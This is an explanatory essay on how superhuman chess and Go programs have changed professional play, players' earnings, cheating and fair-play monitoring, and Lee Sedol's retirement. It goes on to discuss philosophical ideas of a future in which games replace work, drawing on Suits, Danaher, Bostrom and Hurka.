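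Carlsen won about $1.46 million in 2025 and was the only player to pass $1 million, according to BB.LV's *How much did Magnus Carlsen earn* (2026). Firstpost counts 26 players who won more than $100,000. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* lists 297,286 active rated players in June 2026, so about one in 11,000 won that much. Most of the rest are amateurs who never expected to make a living from chess, but even very strong professionals struggle to do so. Nikita Vitiugov, England's highest-rated player and one of the world's top hundred, effectively quit in 2026 because playing at his level didn't pay, according to World Chess' *Below 2700, Chess Doesn't Pay*.

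An essayist in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* estimates that only the best twenty or thirty players make a living from playing, and says this is not new. Most professionals also teach, write or commentate. "You can't make a living if you only play," the grandmaster Maurice Ashley said in The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019). Anicker thinks the larger audience lets more people make a living from chess than before, including streamers who are not especially strong players. But AI could do some of these side jobs. A million people already use Chess.com's new coaches, which include a software version of the former champion Viswanathan Anand.

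Most of the money comes from outside the game. The software company Salesforce sponsors the title match, and Britain's government has pledged £1.5 million for elite chess. Sponsors pay to reach fans who have money to spend, and most of those fans earn it at ordinary jobs.

### How people play now

Professionals prepare with chess programs and memorise what they learn. The former champion Vladimir Kramnik said that top players often play half a game from memory, and sometimes a whole one. In such games, he said, "you play your computer's preparation" (Goodwin, 2022). In the 2018 title match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games, which took more than 50 hours, according to TechSpot. Some people feared that perfect preparation would make chess pointless.

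Many players now choose moves that programs rate slightly lower but that their opponents are unlikely to have studied. At the 2024 Candidates, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu surprised his opponent with a reply that one commentator had not seen in 25 years, and went on to win. Carlsen promotes freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless.

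People also learned new ideas from the programs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, often pushed the pawns at the edge of the board, and grandmasters soon copied it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, the professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often, though they presumably took some of the new moves from the programs.

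Wilkenfeld complains in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* that computers are taking the error, and with it the adventure, out of human chess. Spectators still see plenty of errors, however, and computers help them notice. In 2013 the commentators at the title match worked without a program, so viewers who had one at home often understood the game better than the experts. Since 2014 most broadcasts have shown a bar that moves when a player makes a mistake. Viewers of the 2026 match also get a move predictor and an estimate of each player's chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Anicker thinks people value human players for their ability to fight, suffer and make mistakes.

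People eventually lost their role in finding the best chess moves. After his defeat, Kasparov promoted matches between teams of one person and one computer, in which the person supplied the strategy. By 2017, according to Anicker, a person could only make the computer play worse. The arrangement lasted about twenty years in chess, which may matter to workers who expect to stay useful by guiding AI.

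Cheating has become easy, because a phone can supply better moves than any grandmaster. *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) reports that Chess.com closed 163,856 accounts in May 2026 for breaking its fair-play rules, including 20 belonging to players with official titles. *Chess.com Month in Review* (2021) gave a figure of 19,293 for September 2021, less than an eighth as many, though the site has grown and may have got better at catching people. Chess.com now requires players in some prize events to run monitoring software, and *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports that cheating in prize events has fallen. McGurk and Khachaturov's warning that buyers will need proof of human work, and that this could mean constant surveillance, already applies to players in the monitored events.

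### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, aged 36. According to Business Insider, he said that even if he became the best player through "frantic efforts", he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2024 *New York Times* interview, quoted by The Decoder, he said that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* adds that he could no longer enjoy the game and thought people had lost their awe for creativity and originality.

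Shin and colleagues' findings suggest that Go became more inventive after AlphaGo. That might not have consoled Lee, who saw Go as an art and an expression of his character. A painter might feel much the same about a machine that painted better pictures, even if it gave other painters new ideas.

Other professionals have different reasons for playing or stopping. Vitiugov said he had enjoyed making progress more than playing, and eventually realised he would not progress any further. Carlsen stopped defending his world title after a draining match in 2021 because he lacked motivation, but he still plays and is still ranked first. Anicker quotes an elite player who said in 2024 that he would not play if he couldn't make videos about his games for his audience. These few cases don't show how most professionals feel, but they suggest that a machine's superiority matters most to people who want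 to be the best or to create something new.

Most players were never going to be the best, and an amateur whom thousands of people could already beat has little reason to mind that a machine can too. Full cognitive automation might put many more people in Lee's position, because a surgeon or a scientist may take pride in doing what hardly anyone else can do.

### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games were what would remain if nobody had to work. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

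In the full definition, players pursue a goal they could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. They use only the means the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient ones, such as carrying the ball there. Players accept these limits because the game would not exist without them.

Chess survived Deep Blue because its rules forbid players to ask a program for the best move, however efficient that would be, just as a marathon's rules forbid taking a taxi. A client who needs a contract translated has no reason to rule out any method and will use whichever translates it best, so translators can take little reassurance from the survival of chess players.

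In Suits's utopia, machines supply anything people wish for, nobody has psychological problems, and there is nothing left to discover. One man gets bored and decides to build a house. He could have one instantly, so his carpentry is a game. A scientist who works out an answer he could have looked up is also playing a game. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, because people would do it when they no longer had to do anything else.

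John Danaher, who teaches law in Ireland, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for people and that we should welcome its automation. He worries, though, that machines will also take over science and other activities outside the economy, so that what people do no longer makes much difference to the world. One response would be to merge people with technology so that they could keep up. Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people spend their lives on games and other pursuits with low stakes. It doesn't require headsets or simulations. He argues that people could still master skills, make friends and show virtues such as courage and generosity.

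Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining technology that also removes the reasons for many leisure activities. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could implant knowledge. People could still give themselves artificial purposes, such as finishing a round of golf in fewer strokes. Bostrom also thinks some purposes would survive because other people care who does something. For example, if your friend wants you to finish a marathon yourself and you want to please your friend, a machine cannot run it for you.

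### Would unneeded achievements feel hollow?

Many people would find these lives unsatisfying. Someone who rediscovers a vaccine for fun, after an AI has already found it, saves nobody. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), argues that games are valuable because doing something difficult is valuable in itself. But he also thinks an equally difficult activity is worth more if its goal is good. On his view, a life of games could be good and still lack something that a doctor's life has now.

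Suits saw the problem too. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who decide that life is hardly worth living if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

Chess offers a partial answer. People admired Kasparov enormously when he first became champion in 1985, though little depended on the result even then. So an achievement doesn't have to be useful for others to respect it. Chess players also get the kind of respect that Collier thinks people get from jobs, since a stranger with no connections can earn it by playing well.

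Chess used to be more than a contest. Anicker quotes an old description by the master Siegbert Tarrasch, who placed it on the border between game, art and science. Rival schools argued about how to play, and a strong player could discover something that nobody knew. Programs have now taken over the work of settling those arguments and finding new ideas. Young players still compete as fiercely as ever, but they study openings that programs have already evaluated. Suits's definition of a game still fits this competition, but Lee's unhappiness is largely about the loss of debate and discovery. People who love research for its discoveries might react as he did, even if they could still do research as a game.

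Another limit of competition is that only a few people can rank near the top. Ratings help by letting weak players find equal opponents and win about half the time. Inventing more games would create more champions, though each would probably have fewer admirers.

Nobody has tested whether games could fill a whole life in a society where no one works. Amateurs mostly fit chess around jobs or school, and may enjoy it partly as a break from things that matter more. Professionals play full-time, but winning can help them earn a living. Perhaps the closest example to Suits's grasshopper is an 84-year-old who wrote to thank Chess.com and had been passionate about the game since learning it at 14, but that player probably had a job for much of those seventy years.
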